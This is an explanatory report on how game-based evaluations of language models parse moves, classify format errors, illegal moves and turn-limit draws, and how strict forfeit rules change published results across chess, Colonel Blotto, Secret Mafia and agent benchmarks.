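# Format errors in language-model game play and how evaluations should score them

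## How a model's text becomes a move, and how that can fail

Researchers evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by having them play games. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. The test also gets harder as the opponents improve. The games include chess, poker and social games such as Werewolf, in which players talk, lie and vote each other out.

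Much of the material comes from three projects. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library of at least 57 games played entirely in text. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition built on that library, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, where commercial models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other.

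A language model produces only text, so a program has to find the game move in that text. Sometimes the program finds no move, or finds one that the rules forbid, and the model may then lose a game from a good position. Guertler and colleagues warn that their first rankings depend both on how well a model plays and on how well it understands the rules and the format.

### One turn, step by step

The game engine is the program that tracks the state of the game, enforces its rules and declares the result. The harness is the program between the model and the engine. It writes the prompt, reads the reply and handles unusable replies. The parser, which extracts an action from the model's text, can be part of either program.

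Colonel Blotto, one of the four games in the competition, makes a convenient example because its moves are so short. Two commanders each divide 20 units among three fields, A, B and C, without seeing the other's choice. The larger force takes a field, and whoever takes the majority of fields wins the round. The match lasts nine rounds. One turn goes like this:

1. The engine holds the state: the round number, the score and any allocation that the other commander has already made in secret.
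2. The engine turns the part of the state that this player may see into text. The prompt tells the model that it is Commander Alpha, that it can allocate up to 20 units, and that it must write its move in a form such as [A4 B2 C2].
3. The model generates a reply, often some reasoning followed by a move, say [A7 B7 C6].
4. The parser looks for the bracketed pattern and reads off three numbers: 7, 7 and 6.
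5. The engine checks the numbers against the rules. They add up to 20, so the move is legal.
6. The engine stores the allocation, compares it with the opponent's, updates the score and starts the next round.

In TextArena, the game loop takes a few lines of code. The program gets an observation from the engine, passes it to the model, sends the model's text back to the engine through a function called "step", and repeats this until the engine signals that the game is over. This design is older than language-model game play. *TextWorld* (2018), which presents a toolkit for training software agents on text adventures, has the same loop, with a typed command in place of the model's reply. It also distinguishes parser-based games, where the player must think up a command that the program can parse, from choice-based games, where the player picks from a list.

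Sources often group different failures together because of how "step" works. The template in TextArena's developer guide, *Create a Game*, has one validity check. If the action passes, the engine applies it and checks for a winner. If it fails for any reason, the engine marks an invalid move. An engine that follows the template exactly does not record whether the text was unreadable or the move was forbidden. Sources that do not separate the two usually use the term "invalid action".

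### All possible text and admissible text

*MINDGAMES* defines $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of all token sequences that a language model can generate (tokens are the word pieces that models read and write). For player $i$ in state $s_t$, only a subset $\bar{\mathcal{A}}_i(s_t) \subseteq \mathcal{A}$ is admissible. Any sequence outside that subset is invalid, either structurally or legally.

In Colonel Blotto, an admissible text has the form [Ax By Cz], where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are non-negative integers and $x + y + z \leq 20$. Only 1,771 allocations meet these conditions, out of the enormous number of texts a model could write. A set of moves that a player must write in a fixed syntax like this is a structured action space.

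The formula does not yet say which kind of failure has occurred. For that it helps to treat the parser as a function $\pi$ that maps each text either to a move or to nothing, written $\bot$. Write $L_i(s_t)$ for the moves that the rules allow player $i$ in state $s_t$. Then:

- a text $a$ is a format error if $\pi(a) = \bot$;
- it is a rule violation if $\pi(a)$ is a move but lies outside $L_i(s_t)$;
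- it is admissible if $\pi(a)$ lies in $L_i(s_t)$.

Whether a text is readable depends on the parser. One that looks for brackets, letters and digits returns nothing for "seven, seven and six", so the text is a format error, even though a human reader knows exactly what the commander wants. [A9 B9 C9] parses but breaks a rule, because it spends 27 units out of a budget of 20. The same string would be a legal move with a budget of 30, since legality depends on the rules and the current state.

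On some turns, a model can write anything without making a format error. In the competition's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others, and the game alternates between chat and decisions. Any text is valid during chat, but in the decision phase the model must write tags such as [1 defect] [2 cooperate].

A legal move can still be a bad one. For example, [A20 B0 C0] loses two fields to any opponent who puts at least one unit on each. The sample move in the competition's prompt, [A4 B2 C2], uses only 8 of the 20 units, so a model that copies it plays a legal but very weak move. The engine correctly counts losses from such moves as ordinary losses.

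### Three ways to fail

The third kind of failure is turn-limit exhaustion, in which a game or task uses up its allowed turns and ends undecided. If both commanders write [A7 B7 C6] in all nine rounds, for example, every round is a tie and the match ends with no winner, even though every move was readable and legal. This could plausibly happen, since an even split is the obvious opening and two copies of one model tend to choose the same one.

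Colonel Blotto is a mild case because nine rounds is the full length of a match and the scoring includes a tie worth zero points. In other games, the limit is an outside cap that keeps an evaluation from running forever. The loop in Game Reasoning Arena's *Game Loop & Environment Design* returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. By the usual convention, "terminated" means the game reached its own end and "truncated" means something cut it short. TextArena's guide instead lists running out of turns as grounds for a draw, along with stalemate and mutual agreement, so a reader who sees only "draw" in a results file cannot tell whether the game was hard-fought or aimless.

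*MINDGAMES* uses the same three categories in its own analysis: output that the engine could not parse, output that parsed but broke a rule, and games with no winner within the move budget. They have a clear precedent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, ran 27 language models through eight tasks, among them a digital card game, chores in a simulated household and queries to a database. They sorted the runs that did not end normally into four classes:

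- Invalid format: the model does not follow the format instruction.
- Invalid action: the model follows the format, but the action it selects is invalid.
- Task limit exceeded: the model has not solved the problem when the maximum number of turns is up, or it starts repeating itself for many turns.
- Context limit exceeded: the record of the interaction outgrows the amount of text that the model can take in.

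The first three correspond to format error, rule violation and turn-limit exhaustion, except that the third also includes models stuck in a loop. The fourth is more of a technical stop and affected only two older OpenAI models with a 2,048-token limit.

The models in that study are long out of date, but its figures suggest that the error categories may not be comparable across tasks. In the card game, 38.5% of runs ended in an invalid format and 10.2% in an invalid action. The shares were 53.3% and zero in the database task, and zero and 64.1% in the household task. The tasks probably checked replies differently, since models that kept the format perfectly in one task are unlikely to have failed at it so often in another. The database task verified the format strictly and allowed no second try. The household task offered many fixed options at each turn, and a reply that strayed from them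 presumably counted as an invalid action however it was worded. Liu and colleagues attribute both kinds of error mostly to poor instruction following. They add that the database task required output that resembled, but didn't quite match, text some models had seen in training, and the models fell back on the form they had learned.

### Cases at the borders

Actual replies don't always fit these definitions neatly, and small choices in the software often determine how a reply is classified.

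A log of Colonel Blotto games on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows that a small formatting difference can decide a match. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, plays both sides. The log keeps the full reply in one column and the string that reached the engine in another, so one program cuts the reply down and a second reads what is left. In game 73, the engine accepted the string A7 B7 C6 without the brackets that the prompt asks for. In game 57, it rejected the same string inside single quotation marks. That was the player's second invalid action in a row, which lost it the match. The prompt prints the same allocation in quotation marks as its sample move, so the model may have copied the quotation marks too.

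In game 68, the player sent two replies from which the first program could not extract a move, and the match ended before either side had won anything. The engine's stored error message recommends the syntax "A:5, B:10, C:5", which differs from the prompt's. This message apparently never reached the model, since the logged prompt for its second attempt is identical to the first. The logged game also requires exactly 20 units, while the competition's version allows up to 20, so [A7 B7 C5], which adds up to 19, is legal only in the competition.

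Chess notation causes a similar problem. Game Arena requires standard algebraic notation, in which the most common first move is written e4. TextArena requires the starting and finishing squares in brackets, so the same move is [e2e4]. A model that answers e2e4 on Game Arena has unambiguously identified a legal move, but in the wrong notation. A strict parser would treat this as a format error, while a tolerant one would accept the move. Game Arena's harness is somewhat tolerant and corrects minor variations such as a missing check symbol. Algebraic notation also makes it difficult to separate reading a move from checking it, because the parser may need to consult the board to identify the move. For example, Nf3 means "knight to f3", which is ambiguous if two knights can reach that square.

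A reply can also be cut off before it gives a move. The Game Arena chess prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then finish with a line that begins "Final Answer". Model providers limit the length of a reply, and if the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, that line never appears. The parser finds no move, so the reply counts as a format error, even though the model may have understood the format and a higher limit might have fixed the problem. An evaluation that records only "format error" hides this, so the reason the reply stopped is worth logging with its text.

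If the server times out, there is no text to classify. *MINDGAMES* reports that the organisers discarded these games and did not log them, rather than treating the timeouts as invalid actions. This seems fair if timeouts occur at random, but less obviously so if a model runs out of time mainly in difficult positions, because the discarded games would then be the ones it was most likely to lose.

### What a harness can do with an invalid action

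When the parser or the engine rejects a reply, the evaluation needs a rule for what happens next. Five rules are common, and many evaluations combine them.

- Immediate loss. The engine ends the game and imposes a forfeit, meaning a loss that follows from invalid actions and not from the position on the board. In the competition's version of Codenames, where one teammate gives one-word clues to hidden words on a grid, a clue that reveals one of those words ends the game at once.
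- Retry. The model gets a further attempt at the same move. The harness can explain what went wrong, or say only that something did.
- Default action. The harness plays a legal move in place of the invalid one.
- Skipped turn. Play passes to the next player. One Codenames transcript shows the Red team's guesser finding two words correctly and then failing to give a valid guess, after which the team's turn lapsed.
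- Discarded game. The organisers drop the game from the record, as the competition did after timeouts.

A harness can also prevent some errors, for instance through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required syntax.

Each of these rules affects the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the default action is "cooperate", which the engine substitutes for any invalid decision. Two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, but one who cooperates with a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 5. A model whose output never parses therefore plays as an unconditional cooperator, which is about the easiest opponent to exploit. It finishes every match, and its results look like those of a naive strategy.

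Retry rules differ in which errors they penalize. In Colonel Blotto, the competition imposed a loss after two consecutive invalid actions, but errors further apart did not accumulate. A model could therefore fail on its first attempt in all nine rounds and never forfeit, provided its second attempt succeeded each time. In Secret Mafia, the competition's six-player game related to Werewolf, two consecutive invalid actions in the voting phase removed the player, and the others continued. Invalid actions by the special roles, the Detective and the Doctor, drew no penalty because the engine silently corrected them.

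How much a retry helps depends on the feedback the model receives. Kaggle's guide to writing harnesses includes a message for moves that the parser could read but the rules forbid. It contains the attempted move, a statement that the move is not legal and a request to reconsider. Unlike a bare rejection, this message shows the model which move the parser extracted, so it would reveal if the parser had picked up the wrong string from a long reply.

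Retries are part of the rules in Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which neither side sees the other's pieces. An illegal move has no effect and the same player tries again, according to *Available games*, the list of games in the OpenSpiel game library. A harness that counted those attempts as errors would penalise normal play.

### Three rules on one platform

Game Arena is a single evaluation, but its three games treat invalid actions very differently. In each game, the model gets a text description of the position and its history and must return one action in a prescribed form.

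Chess is the strictest. The model receives the position in a compact one-line code and the list of moves so far. The designers included both because some earlier models misread the code but could follow the moves. The model does not receive a list of legal moves, so in TextWorld's terms this is a parser-based game. TextArena's chess environment, by contrast, shows the player the valid moves. If a Game Arena model proposes an illegal or malformed move, the harness adds one line stating that the move was not legal and asking for another, without explaining why. After four failed attempts, the model loses the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe one frequent mistake, in which a model whose king is in check proposes a move that leaves it there. The move is written correctly but breaks the rules, which suggests that the model has lost track of the board.

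In poker, a model that attempts an illegal action gets one retry. If the retry is also illegal, the harness plays the most cautious move available, which is a check if there is no bet to answer and a fold otherwise. The model loses at most what it has already put into that hand, and the next hand starts with fresh stacks. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, so a single forced fold barely affects the result. In chess, each pair plays only 40 games, and a model that forfeits loses a whole game.

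Werewolf is the most lenient. The model returns a structured record with one field for private reasoning and one for its public action, and the harness reads it with a parser that tolerates minor syntax errors. If the server fails, the harness retries, waiting longer each time. The model forfeits its turn only after parsing has failed a set number of times, and the rules always allow a player to pass anyway. The eight players are split into two teams, so a model that misses a turn can still share in a win.

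A model that tends to leave off the final line, for example, would thus lose whole games in chess, occasional hands in poker and some turns to speak in Werewolf. Each penalty makes some sense for its game. Poker has a natural cautious move and Werewolf allows a pass, but chess has neither, and a random legal move could throw away a won position. Because the penalties differ, it is unwise to compare a model's standing across games without checking how often the rule for format errors was applied to it in each.

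Game Arena uses its chess results to calculate ratings, and TextArena and the competition use all of their results. An Elo rating is a single number, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will win against the other. TrueSkill gives each player two numbers, an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and adjusts both after each match according to how surprising the result was. Guertler and colleagues preferred TrueSkill because it handles teams and games with more than two players, and because it reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo in their experiments. Both systems use only the outcome, so a loss after four illegal moves counts the same as a loss by checkmate, for both the model and its opponent.

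## How often format errors decide games

Counting forfeits like checkmates in a rating hardly matters if forfeits are rare. In published results, they decide anywhere from none to nearly all games, depending on the game, the model and what the engine records as an error. The largest set of figures comes from the NeurIPS 2025 competition, whose organisers released the game logs with the reason each game ended.

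### Failures in the competition

The 944 agents competed on two tracks. One combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other had only Secret Mafia. Each track had an Efficient division, open only to models with published weights and fewer than 9 billion parameters, and an Unlimited division, where teams could also use commercial models such as GPT-5.

In Stage I, an open ladder, teams developed their agents over 25,307 games. For Stage II, the teams froze their agents, the organisers reset the ratings, and a smaller field played another 4,264 games, for a total of 29,571. The number of models fell from 232 to 47 in Colonel Blotto and from 399 to 55 in Secret Mafia.

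*MINDGAMES* reports how many games failed and, separately, what kinds of failure occurred. The table below combines the two. A game counts as failed if it had at least one recorded error or ran out of turns. The last three columns break down only the failed games.

| Game | Stage | Games | Failed | Format errors | Rule violations | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | I | 7,828 | 16.5% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 |
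| Colonel Blotto | II | 1,491 | 8.5% | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Codenames | I | 5,603 | 85.4% | 0 | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| Codenames | II | 879 | 38.6% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Secret Mafia | I | 5,332 | 77.9% | 82.6% | 17.3% | 0 |
| Secret Mafia | II | 882 | 50.3% | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I | 6,544 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | II | 1,012 | 0 | – | – | – |

Format errors are the main cause of failure in Colonel Blotto and Secret Mafia. In Codenames, nearly all failures are illegal clues. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no failures.

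Format errors could have been common in both games despite the zeros. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a default action, so no game can fail, and the published records for Codenames list only illegal clues as errors.

The Secret Mafia figures overstate how often errors decide games. They include errors that the engine silently corrects, so a game counted as "failed" may have continued normally. For example, the winner of the Efficient division played 130 games, and opponents made errors in 129 of them, but at most 65 games, or half, contained an error serious enough to count as a forfeit.

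It is also unclear how many of the Mafia errors were format errors. The Stage II logs contain 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts by a Doctor to protect a player who was already out of the game. *MINDGAMES* attributes both to agents acting on an outdated picture of the game, yet it classifies most of the invalid moves as unparseable output in its failure breakdown. A vote for an eliminated player can be parsed, so if the explanation is right, many of these errors were rule violations and the 79.7% figure is too high.

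### Why the share rose while the errors fell

The format share in Colonel Blotto rose from 62.2% to 89.6% between the stages, which could give the impression that formatting got worse. In fact, format errors became rarer. The other kind of error, allocations that break the unit budget, simply fell much faster:

| Colonel Blotto | Stage I | Stage II |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable input | 815 of 7,828 games (10.4%) | 114 of 1,491 games (7.6%) |
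| Illegal allocation | 479 of 7,828 games (6.1%) | 11 of 1,491 games (0.7%) |

The rate of format errors fell by about a quarter, while the rate of illegal allocations fell by almost 90%. In Secret Mafia, the share barely changed, but the proportion of all games with a format error fell from about 64% to about 40%. These declines do not necessarily mean individual agents improved, since the Stage II field was much smaller and weak entries may have dropped out.

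A single agent also accounts for most of the Stage II failures in Colonel Blotto. The team Odyssean's fine-tuned model, which has 8 billion parameters and played in the Efficient division, forfeited 77 of its 79 games, about 62% of the 125 failures. No more than 13 of the 125 were rule violations, so at least 64 of this agent's forfeits must have been format errors. Without its games, the failure rate would drop from 8.5% to about 3.4%.

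Odyssean had trained the model partly to follow the rules and write actions in the right format. A 97% failure rate therefore looks more like a systematic mismatch between the model's usual output and the parser than like occasional errors. If so, a small change to the output or the parser might have removed more than half of all failures in this part of the competition.

Errors in Secret Mafia were also concentrated. The top five agents in the Efficient division each played more than 100 games, and each had only one game without an error. But across both divisions, about half of the games had no errors. These error-free games must have come almost entirely from other agents, most likely those in the Unlimited division, where the top three entries used GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5-mini team reported no invalid actions.

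### All four games together

To find out whether format errors dominated the competition as a whole, it is necessary to weight each game by its number of failures. Let $n_g$ be the number of games of type $g$, $e_g$ the proportion that failed, and $f_g$ the format share of those failures. The overall format share is then

$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g e_g f_g}{\sum_g n_g e_g}.$$

Stage I had about 10,231 failures. Format errors made up about 41% of them, with about 803 in Colonel Blotto and about 3,431 in Secret Mafia. Rule violations made up another 56%, and turn limits the remaining 3%. In Stage II, about 467 of 909 failures (51%) were format errors, and the rest were rule violations. Format errors occurred in about 17% of all games in Stage I and 11% in Stage II.

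Format errors dominated in two of the four games, but in the competition as a whole they were roughly as common as rule violations. The overall result depends heavily on Codenames, which produced almost half of all Stage I failures but, in the published records, no format errors.

The published counts and percentages don't match exactly. In Colonel Blotto, the counts give format shares of 63.0% and 91.2%, but the published percentages are 62.2% and 89.6%. They would match if ten games in Stage I and two in Stage II moved from one category to the other. The gap is larger in Secret Mafia, where 399 invalid moves out of 444 failures would be 89.9%. If every "invalid move" counts as a format error, the overall shares rise to about 45% and 56%, which still leaves a large minority of rule violations.

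The failure rates are also hard to compare across games because the number of players differs. If each of $k$ players makes an error with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability that a game contains an error is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Any of the six players in Secret Mafia can cause a game to fail, so its 50.3% failure rate corresponds to only about 11% per player. In Colonel Blotto, 8.5% per game corresponds to about 4% per player. Only the two clue-givers can make a recorded error in Codenames, so its 38.6% corresponds to about 22% for each of them. By this measure, giving a legal clue was the hardest of the three tasks, even though more Mafia games failed. These per-player rates are only rough, because a few agents made a large share of the errors.

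### Chess against a random opponent

The competition tested agents that teams had built and tuned for particular games. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested general-purpose models, all with the same prompts. The opponent chose legal moves at random, so the test mainly measured whether a model could finish a game at all.

Each model played 30 games as Black. For every move, the harness started a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, and the model could choose among three actions:

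- get the current board;
- get a list of the legal moves;
- make a move, such as e7e5.

The model had three attempts at each turn of the conversation to give a valid reply, and ten turns to complete a move. It lost the game if it exceeded either limit. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

When a model loses by reaching either limit, Kolasani and colleagues call it an instruction-following failure. On average, these failures ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The random opponent checkmated ordinary models in 2.8% of games and reasoning models in none. Almost all the losses in this test were therefore instruction-following failures.

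However, the published averages seem to cover more than the 44 models that scored above zero, which is the group Kolasani and colleagues describe. In their full results, the 29 ordinary models in that group average only about 41%, and the 15 reasoning models about 9%. The published averages match the full results if they also include the 35 models that scored zero, all of which lost every game through instruction failures. The number of games per model differs somewhat between the two sets of results, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

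The averages also hide large differences between models. Among the 29 ordinary models, 13 failed in fewer than one game in eight, while six failed in at least nine games out of ten. Ten of the 15 reasoning models never failed in this way, and three others account for about 90% of the group's failures. The table shows how games ended for a few models. "Checkmate" includes wins by either side. Where a row adds up to less than 100%, most of the remaining games were draws under the ordinary rules of chess.

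| Model | Too many wrong actions | Ten-turn limit | 100-move limit | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 3.0% | 9.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 90.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.6% | 26.2% | 60.7% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |

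Models that do well at other tasks can still lose many games because of invalid replies. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model in early 2025, lost more than half of its games this way.

### Wrong actions include illegal moves

Some instruction failures have causes other than format errors. In a separate analysis of 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues found that 54 had at least one game end abnormally. On average, 64.79% of these endings came from too many wrong actions, 13.96% from the ten-turn limit and 21.25% from technical errors such as timeouts. They conclude that most failures occur because models cannot call the right tools, rather than because they make illegal moves or get stuck in loops.

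The "too many wrong actions" category doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it also includes illegal moves. A game falls into it when the model gives more than two replies that the harness either cannot parse or cannot execute as a valid move. A model that gives a clearly written but illegal move three times is counted with one that writes three paragraphs of commentary and no move.

The counts of individual mistakes do separate format errors from illegal moves. For every 1,000 moves, the models gave about 123 replies that the harness could not parse and requested about 75 illegal moves, a split of 62% to 38%. If the mistakes that ended games split the same way, format errors would account for about 40% of abnormal finishes. The true figure may be higher. After an illegal move, the harness shows the model the rejected move and the current position, which could help it recover, whereas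 a model that misinterprets the format may well fail three times in a row.

Kolasani and colleagues found cases where a model requested the full list of legal moves, had it in the conversation and still chose an illegal one.

Losses at the ten-turn limit typically happen when a model keeps asking for the board and the legal moves without ever making a move. These requests aren't format errors, because the harness can parse them and they are permitted actions. Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games at this limit, so counting all instruction failures as format errors would misdescribe nearly all of its losses.

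### Games that run out of turns

Few games in the competition ended because they reached the turn limit. This happened in about 200 Codenames games in Stage I (3.6%) and none in Stage II. It was very common in chess against a random opponent. Across the 29 ordinary models that scored above zero, an average of about 52% of games reached the 100-move limit, while 41% ended in an instruction failure (unreadable replies, illegal moves or endless requests). For the 15 reasoning models, the averages were about 22% and 9%.

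GPT-4.5, a typical case, had no instruction failures, but about 91% of its games reached the move limit. A competent player can checkmate a random opponent well within 100 moves, so these draws show weak play rather than a problem with the format. The list of legal moves probably contributes, because a model can stay in the game indefinitely by choosing from the list without a plan.

Step limits also affect tests outside games. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 everyday tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and then emailing a colleague about it. A model could take up to 30 steps, each a single action written in JSON, a common format for structured data. It succeeded only if it completed the task without changing any unrelated file.

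Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, reached the step limit in 10% of tasks, and EuroLLM-9B, the least successful, reached it in 58%. When Ranaldi and colleagues gave each failed task a single cause, the limit accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures, the highest share for any model, or about 38% of all its tasks. The difference between 38% and 58% suggests that many runs that reached the limit were counted under another cause, such as a wrong result.

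Raising the step limit above 30 helped these models very little. Ranaldi and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models with limits from 10 to 50 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 38.4% of tasks with 10 steps, 47.1% with 20, 49.2% with 30 and 49.5% with 50. For the other five models, going from 30 to 50 steps added between 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points. The intended solutions take only two to five main actions, and models that had not finished after 30 steps mostly used the extra steps to reread files and make unproductive edits. A very tight limit can therefore cause failures, but a looser one mostly ends runs that have stopped making progress.

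Time limits also decided some chess games. When o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, played a chess engine, 14 of 63 games ended because the model did not reply within ten minutes. Kolasani and colleagues counted these games as losses, although they had excluded such games from the tests against the random opponent. When they raised the limit to an hour, four of six games still timed out.

### Newer models

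The chess results cover models from early 2025 and before, and the competition took place later that year. Two evaluations from 2026 include newer models and break down the models' failures, although most of the tasks are not games.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven existing agent benchmarks through one harness. The benchmarks cover tasks such as customer service, web search and database queries, as well as the digital card game from *AgentBench*. Another language model helped sort the failed runs by cause. "Reasoning deficit" was the most common cause for three of the four newest models, accounting for 52.1% of failures for Gemini 3 Flash, 49.2% for GPT-5-mini and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common cause was output that the harness could not parse, at 37.8% of failures, compared with 31.8% for reasoning deficits.

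The other models still had format problems. Parsing failures made up 16.9% of failures for Gemini 3 Flash. Faulty tool calls, a separate category that includes malformed calls and calls to nonexistent tools, accounted for 12.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B. The step limit was a bigger problem for some models, accounting for 32.4% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhu and colleagues allowed each agent at most 20 steps, so some of these runs might have succeeded with a few more.

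Ranaldi and colleagues similarly found that the most common cause of failure for the stronger models was a wrong result. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 0.4 malformed actions per task and GPT-5 produced 0.6, compared with 5.1 for EuroLLM-9B. These counts include only cases where the model failed again after a reminder to use JSON. Ranaldi and colleagues also inspected 400 failed runs by hand and attributed 9.6% to output that broke the required format, the least common of six error patterns. The most common, at 24.6%, was editing a file with a name similar to the right one.

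On this evidence, format errors are no longer the main cause of failure for most strong models, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception. This is less certain for games, because developers train models extensively to write JSON and call tools, but probably much less to write a move such as [A7 B7 C6]. The models in both evaluations are also no longer the newest. The downward trend suggests that format errors are even rarer in their successors, but these figures don't show by how much.

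Even a low rate of format errors can decide many games if the rules are strict and the games are long. Suppose a model must make 40 moves and gives an unusable reply 1% of the time. If the first such reply loses the game, the model will forfeit $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, of its games. At an error rate of 5%, it will forfeit about 87%. Allowing one retry per move would reduce that to about 10% if the second attempt is independent of the first. In practice the benefit is likely to be smaller, because a model that has misunderstood the format will often repeat its mistake.

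## The case for scoring an unparseable output as a loss

Scoring an unparseable output as a loss needs a good justification, because a model with a 1% error rate can lose a third of its games this way. Benchmark designers who use such rules argue that an action matters only if it takes effect, and that following a stated format is part of the task. They also value using one rule for every model. Strict scoring gives developers a reason to fix format errors.

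### Only actions that work count

An agent books a flight or edits a file by sending commands to other software, which can use a command only if it is in the expected format. On this view, even a brilliant move is worth nothing if no program can read it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) follows this principle by counting an answer as an illegal move if the parser cannot extract a move from it.

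In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.8 Flash Next to insert an audio file into a presentation. To click, the model had to supply two whole numbers as coordinates, but it wrote them as lists, x=[780] and y=[126]. The harness sent the same request three times without pointing out the error, and all three replies broke the rule. The task ended with a score of zero before the model had clicked on anything. A function that accepts only whole numbers will raise an error when given a list, even if a human can see where the model meant to click.

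Format problems are common in realistic office tasks. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents that use tools such as calendars and email, found problems such as malformed JSON, missing fields and wrong filenames in 75.0% of the runs that did not pass. These mistakes matter in practice because a program that looks for a report under one name won't find it under another. But a run could have several faults, and 95.4% of the failed runs had a missing, incomplete or misdirected update to a tool, so the 75% figure doesn't show how many runs would have passed with correct formatting.

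In a game, this standard can seem out of proportion, because one bad token may cause a loss after forty good moves. The usual reply is that deployed systems can fail the same way, as when one misplaced bracket stops a program that has run correctly for hours. That is true only where the deployed system doesn't allow a retry either, and many interfaces return an error message so that the caller can correct the command and send it again. When Zhao and colleagues added error messages to their test, the same model again got the coordinates wrong, this time by putting both in x, but it corrected the call after the message and completed the task with full marks. An immediate loss is therefore a realistic penalty for something like an overnight job that nobody checks, but a poor model of software that reports its errors.

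A few retries also make the penalty much less sensitive to a single slip. Suppose a model fails each attempt independently with probability $q$ and has $r$ attempts at each move. The probability that it forfeits a game of $m$ moves is

$$1-(1-q^r)^m.$$

With four attempts per move, as in Game Arena's chess, a model would have to fail about 23% of its attempts to forfeit one in ten 40-move games. A forfeit under such a rule is therefore more likely to reflect a persistent problem than an unlucky token. The formula underestimates forfeits when the model repeats its mistakes, as Qwen3.8 Flash Next did when it received the same request three times.

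### The format as part of the task

Kolasani and colleagues call instruction-following a "central goal" of their chess benchmark. In their view, the difficulty is partly choosing a good move and partly expressing it correctly.

The required format is simple. The prompt names the three available actions, gives "make_move e2e4" as an example and tells the model to respond with an action. If the harness finds no action in the reply, it lists the three actions again and requests the exact name and argument. The designers also left out the record of earlier moves, partly because it had made some models worse at following instructions in early trials.

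The games against a random opponent are the first of two phases, and only promising models go on to play a chess engine of adjustable strength. Kolasani and colleagues compare this screening to practical work, where an agent needs a minimal ability to follow instructions before it can solve a task.

The first phase also saves money. At its low reasoning setting, o3 cost about \$8 per game on average and played 197 games against the engine, or roughly \$1,600 in total. Spending that much on a model that cannot finish its games would reveal little about how well it plays chess.

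Screening out such models should also make the engine results easier to interpret, because losses will then mostly reflect poor chess. But the screening was loose enough that o3-mini at its low setting still went on to face the engine after losing 36.7% of its games against the random opponent through instruction failures. Its engine rating may therefore partly reflect how well it followed the format.

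Kolasani and colleagues apply similar reasoning to timeouts. In games against the engine, they counted the model's timeouts as losses to simulate real conditions, where a human player who runs out of time also loses. However, they suspect the delays came from OpenAI's servers or how those servers handle long reasoning. A researcher who wants to know how well the model plays chess should care about the cause, even if a user who needs an answer may not.

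Treating the format as part of the task is harder to defend when the syntax is arbitrary and the player is strong. In *ChessArena* (2025), another chess benchmark, 51.1% of o3's replies in one mode were unreadable. Its rate of top moves was 78.6%, which must cover only the usable replies, since just 47.3% of all replies contained a legal move. In another mode, only 7.4% of its replies were unreadable, but its rate of top moves was almost the same, at 77.2%.

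Zhao and colleagues found even larger effects when they changed only the interface through which models controlled a desktop computer. One interface had a single tool for all actions and coordinates on a fixed scale from 0 to 999. The other had a separate function for each action and used pixel coordinates. The scores are averages out of 100 on the same 55 tasks:

| Model | Single tool | Separate functions |
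|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 81.64 | 28.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.72 | 87.66 |

Either model can look far better than the other, depending on the interface. Qwen scored 53 percentage points lower with separate functions than with the single tool, and format errors explain only part of that drop. Repeated format errors ended 20 of its 55 tasks with separate functions, compared with two with the single tool. Even if Qwen would otherwise have solved all 20, they would account for only about 36 points of the drop. Another 16 tasks reached the limit of 50 replies, up from two with the single tool.

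The desktop results suggest that clear documentation, examples and a few retries do not always give every model a fair chance to learn the syntax, contrary to what defenders of strict scoring can argue. The prompts already described the tools, the coordinates and the required format, and the models had three attempts at each reply. Error messages enabled Qwen3.8 Flash Next to recover from 98.70% of its invalid first replies within the three attempts, across all 126 versions of the harness. But 37.93% of the tasks with at least one such recovery scored zero, so fixing the format was often not enough to solve the task.

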